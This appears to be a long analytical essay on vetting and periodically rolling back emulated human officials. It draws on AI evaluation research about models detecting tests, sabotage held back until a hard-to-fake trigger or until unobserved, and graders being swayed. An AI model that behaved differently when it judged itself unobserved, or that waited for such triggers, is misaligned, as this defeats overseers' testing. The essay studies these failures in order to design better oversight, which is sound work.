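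An emulated regulator who wakes up in charge of the country's chemical plants would have the same grounds for suspicion. But Souly and colleagues add that this suspicion does less damage if the real job provokes it too, and a rollback rule helps ensure that it does. Suppose examiners wake 3,000 test copies and the law allows for 100 real runs. A copy that counts wakings will estimate about a 97% chance that it is in a test, and so will the real official on its first morning. Conduct in tests should therefore be a fair guide to conduct in office early in a run, provided the official's doubts don't make it careless with real licences. The match weakens over the months as the world stays consistent in ways no examiner could feasibly fake.

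The institute's testing software could also take a conversation back to an earlier point and try again, and it often did so when the model refused or voiced suspicion. Souly and colleagues noted that this complicates the results, because the software might simply have retried until the model did not voice suspicion. They reported results separately for the last attempt, any attempt and the average across attempts. Examiners of an emulation will also be tempted to restart a copy that has guessed it is being tested, and they should count every attempt.

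Examiners can add realism by starting from real records. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method that replays real sessions of an AI agent's work and adds the test at the end. For an official, examiners could replay three real weeks at the agency and add the bribe on the last Friday. This works only while the copy makes roughly the same decisions as the real head, because the recorded replies stop making sense once the decisions differ too much.

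Some situations can't be staged. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, a mind that wanted to deceive its testers could resolve to misbehave only after encountering something easy to recognise but hard to produce, such as the factors of a very large number that nobody has managed to factor. Years of consistent dealings with thousands of people could serve the same purpose. The paper suggests two responses. The institution can supervise the official closely whenever something unprecedented appears. Or examiners can look inside the mind, treat any attempt to work out whether it is being tested as a warning sign, and perhaps alter a copy's beliefs so that it is sure the situation is real.

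They are thinking mainly of AI systems that an institution has developed partly to be easy to interpret, and a copied brain was not developed that way. Examiners could ask copies to lie on purpose and record the brain activity, but a person lying on request may differ from one hiding a bribe. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage but warned that a model might have been waiting for some trigger, or until it was confident it would go unnoticed. Examiners would have to attach the same warning to a clean record.

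### How many tests are enough

Suppose 3,000 fresh copies of the candidate each face a different staged situation and all behave well. If the candidate fails in a fraction p of such situations, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^3000, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. A candidate with a higher failure rate would therefore have failed at least once more than 95% of the time. Dividing three by the number of tests gives roughly the same 0.1% limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators rely on it because a trial in which nobody had a particular side effect doesn't show that the drug never causes it.

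Even a 0.1% failure rate per situation makes at least one failure likely over a long time in office. If each run brings ten situations of this difficulty and the law provides for 100 runs, the official faces 1,000 situations. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

That figure assumes the worst failure rate that the tests leave open, and the real rate may be much lower. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the chance that a flaw escapes every test and then appears in use as (1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N], where ε is how often the flaw appears, m is the number of tests and N is the number of uses. For a flaw that appears 0.1% of the time, this is 5% times 63%, or about 3%. The chance is at most about 10.5%, when ε is near 0.03%.

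But this more comforting figure applies only to a candidate whom examiners chose before testing began. If they test twenty candidates who all fail 0.1% of the time, about one will pass by luck and still have a 63% chance of failing in office. Retesting a favourite on new situations until it passes has the same effect. Examiners should publish every failed attempt along with the successful one.

More tests help in proportion. To bring the 63% below 5%, examiners would need about 60,000 clean results, or sixty tests for every real situation ahead. Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation for aircraft software, which must have no more than about a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one system on test, and 114 years with ten thousand. Emulations could be tested much faster. If a legislature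 wants to be 95% confident that some grave abuse happens less than once in 10,000 years of office, it needs 30,000 years of clean testing. A thousand copies running a thousand times faster than a living brain would finish in eleven days. But the staff, company directors and everybody else they dealt with would have to be simulated at the same speed, and the copies might notice.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises doctors who read that a drug caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. The same questions apply to tests of a snapshot. Finding no failures means little if the graders only recognise cash bribes. The rule of three also applies separately to each kind of situation. If 100 of the 3,000 tests involved a favour for a friend, the upper limit on the failure rate for such favours is 3%, thirty times the 0.1%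 limit for all the tests together.

Examiners can learn more from the same number of situations by repeating each one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test question is to draw out a harmful answer, measures how that likelihood rises from the worst 1% of questions to the worst 0.1%, and extends the trend to the much rarer questions that come up in real use. An emulated candidate that gives in once every 500 attempts in its worst situation would probably pass if tested once per situation, but the trend would reveal the risk. The forecasts depend on which questions the testers thought of, so they would still miss temptations unlike any in the set.

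### The same mind makes the same mistake

All these calculations treat situations as independent, which is a poor description of an official who starts every run as the same person. Suppose the agency head's one weakness is that it gives in when a tearful plant manager says that five hundred jobs depend on a licence. Suppose also that this happens about once a year, and that the examiners never staged it. The head fails in its first run, then in its second, and quite possibly in all hundred. If the examiners had staged the situation even a few times, they would have seen the weakness. Shared flaws therefore make a hundred runs without a failure more likely than the 37% that independence implies, but they also make the bad cases much worse.

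People who work separately can still make similar mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-warning program without consulting each other, then ran every program on the same million test cases. Six programs never failed, and the rest got more than 99% of the cases right. But several programs failed on the same case much more often than independence would predict, and on some cases eight failed together. The students also named similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

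Any plan to have copies check one another depends on how independent their errors are. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each fail once in a million uses, run once a second, and settle disagreements by vote. If the programs fail independently, the chance of a wrong result in an hour is about one in a hundred million. Without independence, it could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred. Three copies of one regulator voting on a licence would be near the high end of that range whenever the regulator has a blind spot, because all three would share it. The vote would mostly catch mistakes that only one copy made.

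Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that anyone with exact copies of a mind could experiment on them to find its psychological weak points, perfect an attack, and then use it on every other copy. A chemical company with a stolen snapshot could rehearse its licence application ten thousand times. The failure rate from the tests would then not predict how the official would handle the application, because the company would choose which situation the official met.

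Shared flaws do have the advantage of making audits easier. When auditors discover that the fourth run gave way to the tearful manager, they know what to look for in the first three, and they can test a copy of the snapshot in the same situation that afternoon. An auditor who finds a fault in one living official learns much less about the next.

### Approving and storing the file

Copies of the candidate would be useful for building the tests. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that testers at least as capable as the mind under test can spot any detail that might reveal that it is a test. No one is better placed to do this than a copy of the candidate. But a copy would share the candidate's blind spots, so people with different careers and politics should grade the results.

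The graders need protection from the candidate as well. An engaging official might win over its interviewers one by one, and the three writers acknowledge that some tests could shift the testers' own values. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026), a paper on AI agents, requires that the component that diagnoses drift not be open to the influence that caused it. So some graders should see only the official's decisions and never speak to it.

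Political rivals may not trust each other's examiners. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with machines that enforce treaties, where a skilled builder could hide a weakness from the other side's inspectors. They suggest that the less technically skilled side should build the machine and the more skilled side should inspect it. For a snapshot, this would mean that the party with the weaker engineers commissions the scan and the training, and the party with the stronger ones examines the file. Who decides if they disagree depends on who controls resets in general.

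Storing the snapshot file is relatively easy. Error-correcting codes repair small faults, and copies in many places protect against fires and floods. To detect tampering, examiners can compute a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number that would almost certainly change if even one bit of the file changed. They can publish it on the day of approval, and technicians can recompute it before every rollback.

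A matching fingerprint proves that the file is the same, but not that the approval still applies. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a security study of software agents, describes how restoring an intact saved state can carry an old approval over to something that nobody checked. An emulation would have the same problem if an update to the software that runs it slightly altered the simulated chemistry, because the same file would then produce a mind that no examiner had tested. The approval should therefore specify the software version, settings and running speed, and a change in any of them should lead to new tests.

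### Keeping the snapshot or approving a later one

The snapshot becomes more out of date with every run. After twenty yearly runs, the agency head still wakes up expecting the first year, but most of its colleagues have retired and companies use processes it has never heard of. It has more to catch up on each time, and learning about two decades of change in a few weeks might itself shift its values. The approval also becomes less informative, because the examiners tested how this mind handles the problems of twenty years ago. However, an out-of-date copy is easier to test, because it can't tell an invented present from the real one.

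An agency can respond by approving the official's state at the end of a good run as the new snapshot. This keeps everything the official learned, along with any drift the examiners missed. Suppose the examiners measure the share of applications that the official approves without asking a question, which starts at 10%, and accept a rise of up to two percentage points at each renewal. After ten renewals the share could be 30%, although no examiner ever saw a change of more than two points.

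Comparing each new state with the original as well as with the previous one would stop this slide, but only in the things that the examiners measure. If each renewal had a 5% chance of letting through a harmful change that the tests miss, the chance of at least one getting through over twenty renewals would be 64%. Renewal preserves a change that the next rollback would otherwise have erased, and makes it part of the official whom later examiners use as their standard.

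A safer option is to teach the old snapshot instead of replacing it. For researchers and engineers, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests finding the smallest change to a trusted system that gives it a needed skill, and then testing the result. The agency could start a copy of the original snapshot, teach it new chemistry and law for three subjective months away from the office, and test it again before approving it. The copy would never have held power or met a company director. It would also lack whatever a person can only learn by doing the job, so this method suits an agency whose knowledge mostly fits in manuals. Where judgement about people matters most, examiners may occasionally have to approve a later state of an emulation that has served in office, and they would then need a way to tell learning from drift.

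### Telling drift from learning

Another hypothetical emulated official heads a mine-safety inspectorate. During her vetting she said she would never close a mine on an anonymous complaint, because rivals and angry former employees abuse them. In the seventh month of her run she ignores an anonymous warning about a ventilation fan, and four miners die. Her staff then review 200 old anonymous complaints and find that inspectors later confirmed 130 of them, about the same proportion as for signed ones. From then on she closes a mine for a day whenever someone reports bad air, even anonymously. Most people would say she changed her mind for a good reason, but would the examiners be able to see that?

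*AGI and Lock-in* gives three signs of drift in a mind that has learned new things. One is that its wishes plainly contradict values the original mind stated clearly. Another is that an accurate summary of its wishes or reasoning would convince the original that the changed mind had broken a rule the original never wanted broken. The last is that its judgement depends on things it agrees should not matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

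The mine inspector looks guilty by the first sign because she does exactly what she said she would never do. She had stated a rule, but she cared about keeping liars from closing mines. Examiners could avoid much of this confusion by asking candidates, before the save, for the reasons behind their rules and the evidence that would change their minds.

The sign that relies on a summary depends on who writes the summary. "She now closes mines on the word of people who won't give their names" is accurate, and it would appall her earlier self. An account that also includes the deaths and the 200 files is just as accurate, and her earlier self would probably agree with her. The three writers propose having limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make the less-informed mind object. Here they would quickly find the damning sentence, so someone should have the job of writing the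 best honest defence, and the earlier self should be able to question her later self before deciding.

To check for the sign about order, examiners would brief ten copies of the snapshot with the same material in different sequences. Some would read about the deaths first, others the complaint figures or the companies' evidence of malicious tips. If nearly all ten decide on one-day closures, the evidence accounts for her decision. If only the copies that started with the deaths do, she may be acting out of shock. This looks like the most useful of the three, because it tests whether the reasons are enough without the experience. But it can be unfair. If the inspector changed her mind while sitting with the miners' families, copies that only read about the visit might not change theirs, and the procedure would count as drift a change that many people would call moral growth.

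The agency head who went easy on the tidy company shows the opposite pattern. It had never said that it would not grow fond of a director, so its leniency contradicts no earlier statement. But a summary saying that it asks fewer questions of a company whose director it likes would alarm its earlier self, and copies that read all the files but did not attend the conferences would see no reason for leniency.

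Bostrom and Shulman list a related safeguard against harmful changes to digital minds, in which earlier saved states could approve or veto later changes after seeing their effects. This comes close to applying the definition of drift directly, since the official as vetted decides whether she endorses the change. The mine inspector would probably pass this test. Her earlier self could see that accidents had fallen and that a few closures had turned out to be groundless, and judge whether the gain in safety justified those closures.

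The veto is less reliable when good effects take time. If a regulator's snapshot underrates the risk of battery fires, it would probably reject a later self that had moved half its inspectors to battery plants, unless a plant had already burned down. An approval can mislead too, because the earlier state is the same person. A clever but bad argument that won over the later self may well win over the earlier one, and the later self will know better than anyone how to present it persuasively. Someone other than the later self should at least choose what the earlier state reads.

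It also matters which earlier state judges a renewal. If each state judges only the next one, every change can look small while the official drifts far from the original. A fresh copy of the original snapshot should judge every renewal, so that earlier briefings don't affect it. The state seeking approval should have no vote. Bostrom and Shulman warn of changes in motivation that people come to regret too late, because the new motives make them unwilling to go back.

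When the signs disagree, the inspectorate can keep the old snapshot and put the complaint figures in the handover record. The next morning the inspector will again believe that anonymous complaints are worthless, but she will read a count of 200 files that contradicts this. If the figures changed her mind once, they will probably change it again. Whatever she learned from the families would be much harder to write down.

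## Setting the interval between rollbacks

The one-year interval in the licensing agency example is arbitrary. A shorter interval gives drift less time to build up, but the agency loses work more often, because the successor has to relearn the job after every rollback.

### Weighing lost work against drift

Let T be the length of a run in days, and let C be the loss from one rollback, measured in days of the official's work. Most of C is the value of the work lost while a restored official relearns what the job requires. Suppose drift does no harm at the start of a run and the daily harm then grows by h each day, reaching hT by the end.

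On a graph, the harm over one run is a triangle T days wide and hT high, with an area of hT²/2. Adding C and dividing by the T days of the run gives the average loss per day:

C/T + hT/2

Increasing T shrinks C/T and increases hT/2. Their product is always Ch/2, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting C/T equal to hT/2 gives the best interval, T = √(2C/h). A rollback is therefore due when the total harm from drift since the last one reaches the cost of another.

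If one day's work counts as 1, C is 20 and h is 0.0002, then each rollback loses twenty days of work, and by day 100 drift does daily harm worth 2% of a day's work. The best interval is about 447 days, and the average loss is about 9% of the official's output, half from relearning and half from drift. Halving C would shorten the best interval to about 316 days and reduce the loss to about 6%.

These inputs are illustrative. An agency with a working emulation could estimate C fairly well by restarting copies of the snapshot in a simulated agency and timing how long they take to become fully productive. Nobody can yet measure h, because no emulation has ever held office and the experiments on living people last only minutes. The legislature also has to make a political judgement about how to measure a corruptly issued licence and a lost fortnight of work in the same unit.

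Because the formula takes a square root, errors in its inputs matter less than they might seem to. If drift is four times as fast as the legislature assumed, the interval will be twice as long as it should be, and the loss will be 25% above the minimum. On the figures above, a yearly rollback loses 9.1% instead of 8.9%, so the legislature may as well pick a convenient date.

But a 9% loss is large, and some kinds of drift would do less harm if left alone. Suppose the harm grows at the same rate for 250 days and then levels off at 5% of a day's work. An agency that never restored its head would lose 5% in the long run, and every rollback schedule would lose more. Rollback is worth using only if the loss at the best interval is below the level where the harm would stop growing on its own.

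### When drift does not grow steadily

Drift might accelerate, for example if an official who enjoys flattery attracts more flatterers. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the time in office and reaches the same level as before on day 447. The best interval is then about 406 days, only slightly shorter than under steady drift. But doubling the best interval raises the loss by two-thirds, compared with a quarter when drift is steady. A legislature that suspects acceleration should therefore choose an interval shorter than its best estimate.

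An official might also turn crooked suddenly, perhaps when somebody makes the right offer, and stay that way. Suppose the chance of this is one in 5,000 on any day, and a crooked official does enough harm to cancel out its work. The expected harm then grows by about 0.0002 a day, as before, so the best interval is roughly the same. The public would see a quite different pattern, though, with months of serious abuse in about one run in twelve and none in the rest.

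In this case the rollback ends corruption that nobody has noticed, provided whoever made the offer doesn't make it again, but it doesn't make future corruption less likely. If everyone could see the official become corrupt on the day it happened, the agency could restore the snapshot that evening, and scheduled rollbacks would have drawbacks but no added benefit.

Finally, the change might be complete within days, which is closer to what the experiments on power suggest. Suppose the harm climbs to 10% of a day's work over the first five days and stays there. Each rollback then saves about a quarter of a day's work over the next five days but loses twenty days' work, so rollbacks aren't worthwhile at any practical interval. The legislature would have to choose a different person or give the office less power instead.

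### Officials that run faster than people

If experience is what changes an official, the law should set the interval between rollbacks in subjective time and require a tamper-proof log of the speed at which the official has run. An emulation running at 100 times human speed gets through 447 subjective days in about four and a half calendar days. If the law required a rollback once per calendar year, that emulation would serve for a subjective century between rollbacks.

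Catch-up time is harder to convert. If the successor can relearn the job by reading, twenty subjective days of catching up take less than five hours of calendar time. But if it has to spend five calendar days in meetings with living staff, it loses 500 subjective days of work, even if it runs slower during the meetings. With C at 500 and h unchanged, the best interval is about 2,236 subjective days, or 22 calendar days, and the average loss is about 45%, so a rollback rule probably can't work for a fast official that depends on slow colleagues.

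The speed may also change how drift happens. An hour-long phone call with an ordinary human would last more than four days for this official, so friendships with company directors would develop slowly in its subjective time. Long stretches with nobody to talk to might change it in other ways.

### What engineers do with ageing software

Programs that run for a long time tend to slow down or crash as small errors build up, such as repeated failures to release memory. In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) described stopping a program in an orderly way and immediately restarting it in a clean state when few people are using it. A long calculation can restart from a saved checkpoint, which is close to what a rollback does to an official. The researchers worked out when restarting is worthwhile and used the method in an AT&T system that collected billing data. Dohi,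 in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, extended their model to find the schedule with the lowest expected cost per unit of time, the same measure used in the formula above.

The best interval between rollbacks depends on how failure times vary as well as on their averages. In *Cost-Effective Software Rejuvenation Combining Time-Based and Inspection-Based Policies*, Carnevali, Paolieri and colleagues (2025) modelled a network controller that takes four hours on average to develop a hidden error and another fourteen to fail because of it. Their best restart interval was 420 minutes, but it rose to 600 when they kept the averages and assumed a simpler pattern of variation around them. For emulated officials, nobody knows the averages or the pattern of variation.

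Engineers also restore machines that seem healthy. *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, by Castro and Liskov, describes a service that runs on several machines, each with its own copy of the data. Users rely on answers that enough machines agree on. An attacker who takes over one machine can let it behave normally while working on the others, so waiting for a symptom would give the attacker time to capture a third of them. Each machine therefore has a timer that regularly interrupts it and starts a recovery, using a small program that nobody can alter without physical access. The service can survive any number of break-ins over its lifetime as long as fewer than a third of the machines are compromised within a short window. In the experiments, that window could be as short as two to ten minutes with little effect on speed.

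A corrupt official would also have every reason to look normal, so this argument for restoring on schedule carries over well, but much of the rest does not. Restarting the network controller takes at most four minutes in every 420, and the cluttered memory it clears is of no use to anyone. An official loses twenty days in every 447, along with everything it learned since the snapshot. A recovering machine can fetch up-to-date data from other machines and check that it is right, whereas the only full copy of what an official learned is in the mind that may have drifted.

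Castro and Liskov also warn that their technique is not useful when machines are likely to fail together, and suggest running different software under different administrators. Runs of the same official fail together, so rollback won't stop anyone whose methods work faster than the interval. Unlike a server, the official also knows that the rollback is coming.

### Conduct near a known end date

Brazil provides the best-known evidence on how politicians behave when they know they are leaving. Its mayors may serve at most two terms in a row, and in 2003 the federal government began auditing towns chosen by lottery. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used audits of 476 towns to compare first-term mayors, who could run again, with second-term mayors, who could not. The auditors' reports linked 5.5% of the audited money to corruption under first-term mayors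 and 7.4% under second-term mayors. After adjusting for differences in town and mayor characteristics, Ferraz and Finan estimated that mayors who could be re-elected misappropriated 27% less.

Second-term mayors have also been in office longer, so the gap might mean that mayors learn to be corrupt. A rollback would undo that learning but might recreate the last-term problem at the end of every run. Ferraz and Finan can't rule out learning, but their evidence mostly suggests that second-term mayors are more corrupt because they can't run again. The gap remained when they compared second-term mayors only with first-term mayors who had held the job before. It disappeared for faults that voters rarely notice, such as badly stored medicine, which a mayor seeking votes has less reason to avoid. The gap was about ten percentage points in towns with no local newspaper or radio station, but only 1.4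 points in towns that had one.

The result has held up only in part. Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, had a language model read 2,197 of the audit reports, covering 2003 to 2015. They found the gap again in the original period, almost none from 2005 to 2012, and a large one from 2013 on. Over the whole period, the effect was smaller than in the original study and statistically significant on only one of three measures. The changes over time are probably due in part to prosecutions, which became more common for mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 and then less common for those elected in 2012. Mayors who expect prosecution after leaving office have a reason to behave in either term.

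An official close to a fixed rollback date is somewhat like a mayor in a final term, because nobody who remembers its last weeks in office will be there to take the blame for them. But unless it can tell its successor where the money is, it has little reason to steal for its own later use, because it will forget the theft. A mayor could enjoy the money for decades. The official's remaining temptations are acts that pay off before the date or benefit somebody else, such as granting a licence to a friend's company, taking revenge on a rival, or making a drastic decision in favour of a cause.

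Much depends on how the official regards its successor. One of the self-sacrificing emulations that Shulman describes might care about the next run as if it were its own future, which would make it more like a mayor who is sure of re-election. In Brazil, being sure of re-election did little to improve mayors' conduct. Ferraz and Finan estimated that the gap in corruption between first- and second-term mayors vanished once the mayor's party held about 55% of the council seats, presumably because a first-term mayor with a safe seat had little to lose.

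A legislature could give the official something to lose by allowing the next run only if independent auditors approve of the last one. This would influence only an official that cares about its successor. The audit date should also be unpredictable, because an official might save its most presentable work for the weeks before the audit. Ferreira and Bugarin (2024), in *Re-election, Fiscal Rules and Federalism*, found a similar pattern among first-term Brazilian mayors who had faced competitive elections, who increasingly concentrated their spending in election years.

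A known end date can also reduce an official's effort. According to *The effects of electoral incentives on fiscal policy*, Portuguese mayors who could not run again did less to start new investments and win grants from central government. If an emulated official worked at half its usual pace for the last twenty days before each rollback, that would add ten days of lost work per rollback, raising C from 20 to 30. The best interval would then rise to about 548 days and the loss to about 11%.

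But an approaching exit can also discourage other people from joining in corruption. Rodriguez (2025), in *Effectiveness of Term Limits Combating Administrative Corruption*, compared Portuguese towns in 2013 where the law barred the mayor from running again with similar towns where it did not. Career public servants committed far fewer corruption-related offences where the mayor had to leave, which fits the idea that an illicit deal is worth less when it will soon end. Among American governors, *Term limits and corruption* (2026) estimates that effects in the term before last can make corruption 28% more frequent, but that the amounts involved shrink by more than enough to offset this. It infers the total amount of corruption from state economic growth, which is a rough guide.

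None of these politicians expected to forget anything, so the comparison can only suggest what to look for in emulated officials. Examiners could check for it directly by telling some test copies that their rollback is a week away and others that it is six months away, then comparing their decisions.

### Fixed dates, random dates and warning signs

A fixed date lets everybody check whether the rollback took place. But the official also knows which week is its last before the rollback, and companies know exactly when to collect on a favour.

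The legislature could avoid a predictable last week by rolling the official back with the same small probability every day. But some runs would then be very long by chance, and long runs do the most harm. On the illustrative figures, even with the best daily chance, about one in 316, the average loss rises from 9% to almost 13%.

A mixed rule makes the loss much smaller. Suppose the law guarantees 300 days and then imposes a 1% chance of rollback each day. Runs last 400 days on average, the loss is about 9.3%, and the official never reaches a day that it knows will be its last. About one run in twenty would continue past day 600. A legal maximum would prevent that, but the few runs that got close to it would again have a known end date.

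Random dates could also allow whoever makes the draw to reset an inconvenient official the day before an important ruling and call it chance. Brazil's auditors dealt well with this kind of suspicion by drawing the towns to be audited alongside the national lottery and inviting journalists and political parties to watch.

The agency could instead wait for a warning sign before rolling back, such as a fall in the number of questions the head asks about a favoured company. *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*, by Garg, Huang and colleagues, combines corrective rollback to a checkpoint after a failure with preventive restarts before one. Rolling back only on a warning sign would avoid unnecessary catch-up while the official is doing well. But it would miss an official that hides its drift, and false alarms add up quickly. If examiners test the head every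 month and the test wrongly reports drift 5% of the time, more than half of all honest runs will end by mistake within fifteen months. Requiring two bad results in a row would cut that to about 3% if the errors were independent. They might not be, since an honest official with an unusual but sound policy would look suspicious every month.

Outsiders could also cause a false alarm on purpose. A mining company facing a strict inspector would want to find out which behaviour makes examiners restore her, and might provoke it. And if examiners rely on the same sign for years, the official can learn to avoid showing it.

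Carnevali and colleagues combine tests of a network controller with a deadline for restarting it. After each test, the operator either restarts the controller or waits for the next test, and after a set number of tests the operator restarts it regardless. This made the controller more reliable than a fixed schedule did, with a small loss of running time. An agency could do the same by saving the head's state each month, testing a copy of it, and rolling back by a fixed deadline whatever the results. The monthly copies would also give the agency its first real evidence about h.

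An institution with several emulated heads can also stagger their rollbacks. Castro and Liskov never recover more than about a third of their machines at once, because recovering more could interrupt the service even without an attack. A board of four officials on 447-day runs would roll back one member about every 112 days, and at least one of the other three would always remember most of the past year. The four should be emulations of different people, for the same reason that the machines should run different software.

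Staggering the rollbacks has a drawback that Castro and Liskov's machines avoid by checking the data they fetch. If the board has gradually become lenient towards the industry it regulates, each restored member would learn what counts as normal from three colleagues who had already changed, and might well adopt their standards within weeks. Restoring all four on the same day would prevent this, but the board would then remember none of its work since the snapshots were taken.

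## Carrying institutional knowledge across a rollback

The figure of twenty lost days per rollback was only an illustration. The real catch-up time could be five days or a hundred, depending on what the official forgets and how much of that knowledge notes and colleagues can replace.

### What the official forgets

By the end of its first year, the head of the licensing agency knows a great deal that is already on file, such as which plants hold licences and what inspectors found at each. Losing this knowledge in a rollback does little lasting harm because the restored official can read the files again, although it won't know which of several hundred matter this month.

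Promises carry over almost as easily if somebody writes them down the day they are made. If the head agreed to give the industry association two weeks' notice of inspections, one line in the handover record is enough for the successor to know. Unwritten promises are harder. If the head remarked over lunch that an application looked fine, the applicant will remember the remark, perhaps as more favorable than the head intended, and the successor can't contradict the applicant.

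The reasons behind past decisions survive less well. Agencies write their official reasons with a court in mind and tend to leave out options that the head considered and rejected. The successor has an advantage over other newcomers, because the same mind looking at the same facts will often arrive at the same reasons. But it can't reconstruct a reason that depended on something it no longer knows, such as a week of trouble with one type of valve.

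Knowledge of particular people is even harder to write down. The handover record can warn the successor to check one inspector's reports against the laboratory results, but it can't easily convey which engineers the head learned, over a year of meetings, go quiet when they are worried. Notes about people are also a likely way for drift to enter the record. A note that a company's director is reliable is useful if true, but it may only reflect the head's fondness for the director. The successor would then adopt the conclusion without the feeling behind it, and may trust it more because it recognises the prose as its own.

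Skill is the hardest thing to pass on in a record. By autumn the head can sense at a glance when someone has tidied the numbers in a pressure test. It could list some of the signs it looks for, but probably not all, and its successor would still need practice to spot them.

The length of the record is also a problem. If the head writes two pages every working day, that is about 500 pages a year, which the successor can read in two days at 30 pages an hour. After twenty runs there are 10,000 pages, which would take about 42 working days to read, twice the catch-up time assumed so far. So somebody has to condense the record, and that person partly decides what the head will know.

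### What turnover did to Brazilian schools

In Brazil, a new mayor can replace many of the staff who run public services. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) measures what a government loses when people leave by comparing towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. Pupils in town-run schools scored 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower after a change of party.

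In slides on the same work, Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2018) reported results from the 2008 and 2012 elections, with about 2,300 close contests and 400,000 pupils. A change of party raised the share of headmasters who were new to their school by 28 percentage points and the share of new teachers by 11 points. Scores fell by about 27% of the improvement an average town made over four years, and the estimated effect lasted at least three to five years. In schools the town did not run, a new mayor had no measurable effect on staff or scores.

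The new headmasters had less experience and education than those they replaced, and the new teachers had less education. These differences explain roughly 25% to 40% of the fall. Akhtari and colleagues suggest that disrupted programmes and weaker cooperation among staff caused the rest, since headmasters and teachers in these towns gave worse reports of how their schools operated.

It is unclear how widely the Brazilian result applies in other countries. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced it and applied the same method to Chile, where he found no effect on test scores.

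The Brazilian findings are fairly encouraging for a rollback rule. A successor is exactly as able as its predecessor was on the first day, so the agency would avoid the part of the loss that came from weaker recruits. More importantly, the damage seems to have come from replacing the people who did the work, and rolling back the agency head leaves the inspectors and clerks in their jobs. But the same findings suggest that one remedy for entrenchment, making the head's senior appointments lapse at each rollback, could do harm. If an outside body took months to confirm the good appointees, or replaced most of them, the agency could suffer much as the schools did.

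The disruption can also start before the handover. Toral (2024) found in *Turnover* that Brazilian mayors who had lost an election dismissed temporary employees and hired more civil servants before leaving, and that health services declined before the winner took office. A legislature could bar an emulated head from making appointments in its last weeks, and require it to keep the handover record up to date all year instead of rushing to complete it at the end.

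### Working from notes

An experiment by the research organisation Ought shows how hard it can be to continue someone else's work from their notes and code. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers took ten-minute turns at solving mathematical puzzles. Each player continued from what previous players had left, without having seen any of the work before. Goldhaber and Evans write in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them (an average of 72 minutes each), and solved four.

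That looks dreadful, though the comparison is loose. Nobody timed the same people working alone on the same puzzles, the players were new to the format, and 15 of the 40 puzzles never got beyond five players.

One chain reached 41 players and still failed, probably because of a single wrong line of code that nobody could find in ten minutes. An error in a handover record could last in the same way if each successor is too busy to check a figure that all the previous ones accepted. One player described spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document with no clear next step. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle.

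Goldhaber and Evans also mention a study in which people passed on strategies for using a tool. Passing on a theory of why a strategy worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because that person stopped experimenting too soon. This is a reason to record the agency head's observations separately from its explanations, and to have the successor read the observations first.

Buck Shlegeris, who invented the game and described it online as bshlgrs (2017), expected it to get easier as turns got longer, from impossible at ten seconds to much more manageable at two weeks. He thought he could do some kinds of programming in relay in less than twice the usual time, but would be much slower if the previous programmer's style were very different from his.

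A restored official would be well placed on both counts, because a year is a long turn and the notes come from someone with the same training, vocabulary and habits. One of Ought's players said the game already felt like collaborating with himself across time. But the writer of the notes has a year of experience that the reader lacks, and may have forgotten what used to be confusing.

Because the successor is the same person, its early mistakes are also predictable. Suppose the head wasted three weeks in its first run because it misread a rule on gas storage. A different newcomer might read the rule correctly and make other mistakes, but the successor will very likely misread it again, so one sentence in the record can save three weeks in every later run.

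To test the record, technicians could start a copy of the snapshot a month before the rollback, give it the record and some recent cases, and note its mistakes. The outgoing head could then rewrite the passages that misled it. Departing ministers can't do this with their successors. But the test would mean creating a mind for a few days' work and then stopping or archiving it, which has its own moral drawbacks.

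### Whether one mind can keep improving

In an objection to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that a scheme in which one central emulation allows only brief copies of itself can suffer from "greatly reduced innovation", because it is difficult to merge what copies learn at different tasks into one mind. Brief copies would lose something even if they all did the same task, because people improve their methods by working on something for a long time and building on what they learned earlier. When a copy stops after a short job, its improvements are lost, and the next copy starts from the same place.

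A rollback has the same effect on an official over a longer period. Suppose an official that keeps its memories becomes 10% more productive every year. After ten years it is about 2.6 times as productive as when it started. An official rolled back every year reaches about 1.6 times if its notes carry half of each year's gain to the next run, and never gets past 1.1 without notes. Real officials don't improve so steadily, but the example shows that the loss from forgotten improvements grows with the number of runs. The interval formula misses this because it assumes the same catch-up loss for every rollback.

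He concedes that within some range of tasks it makes sense for copies of one intensely trained emulation to do all the work. How much that helps depends on the office. Checking licence applications is a narrow job, but the agency's head also has to argue with ministers, manage staff and respond to unforeseen accidents, and may need to get better at each in a different way.

Shulman had already proposed a partial answer. When a job takes longer than an emulation can stay at its peak, he suggests taking a new snapshot once it has learned what the job requires, then copying that. He also imagines teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, testing them all, and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. Emulations would then improve through training instead of time in office.

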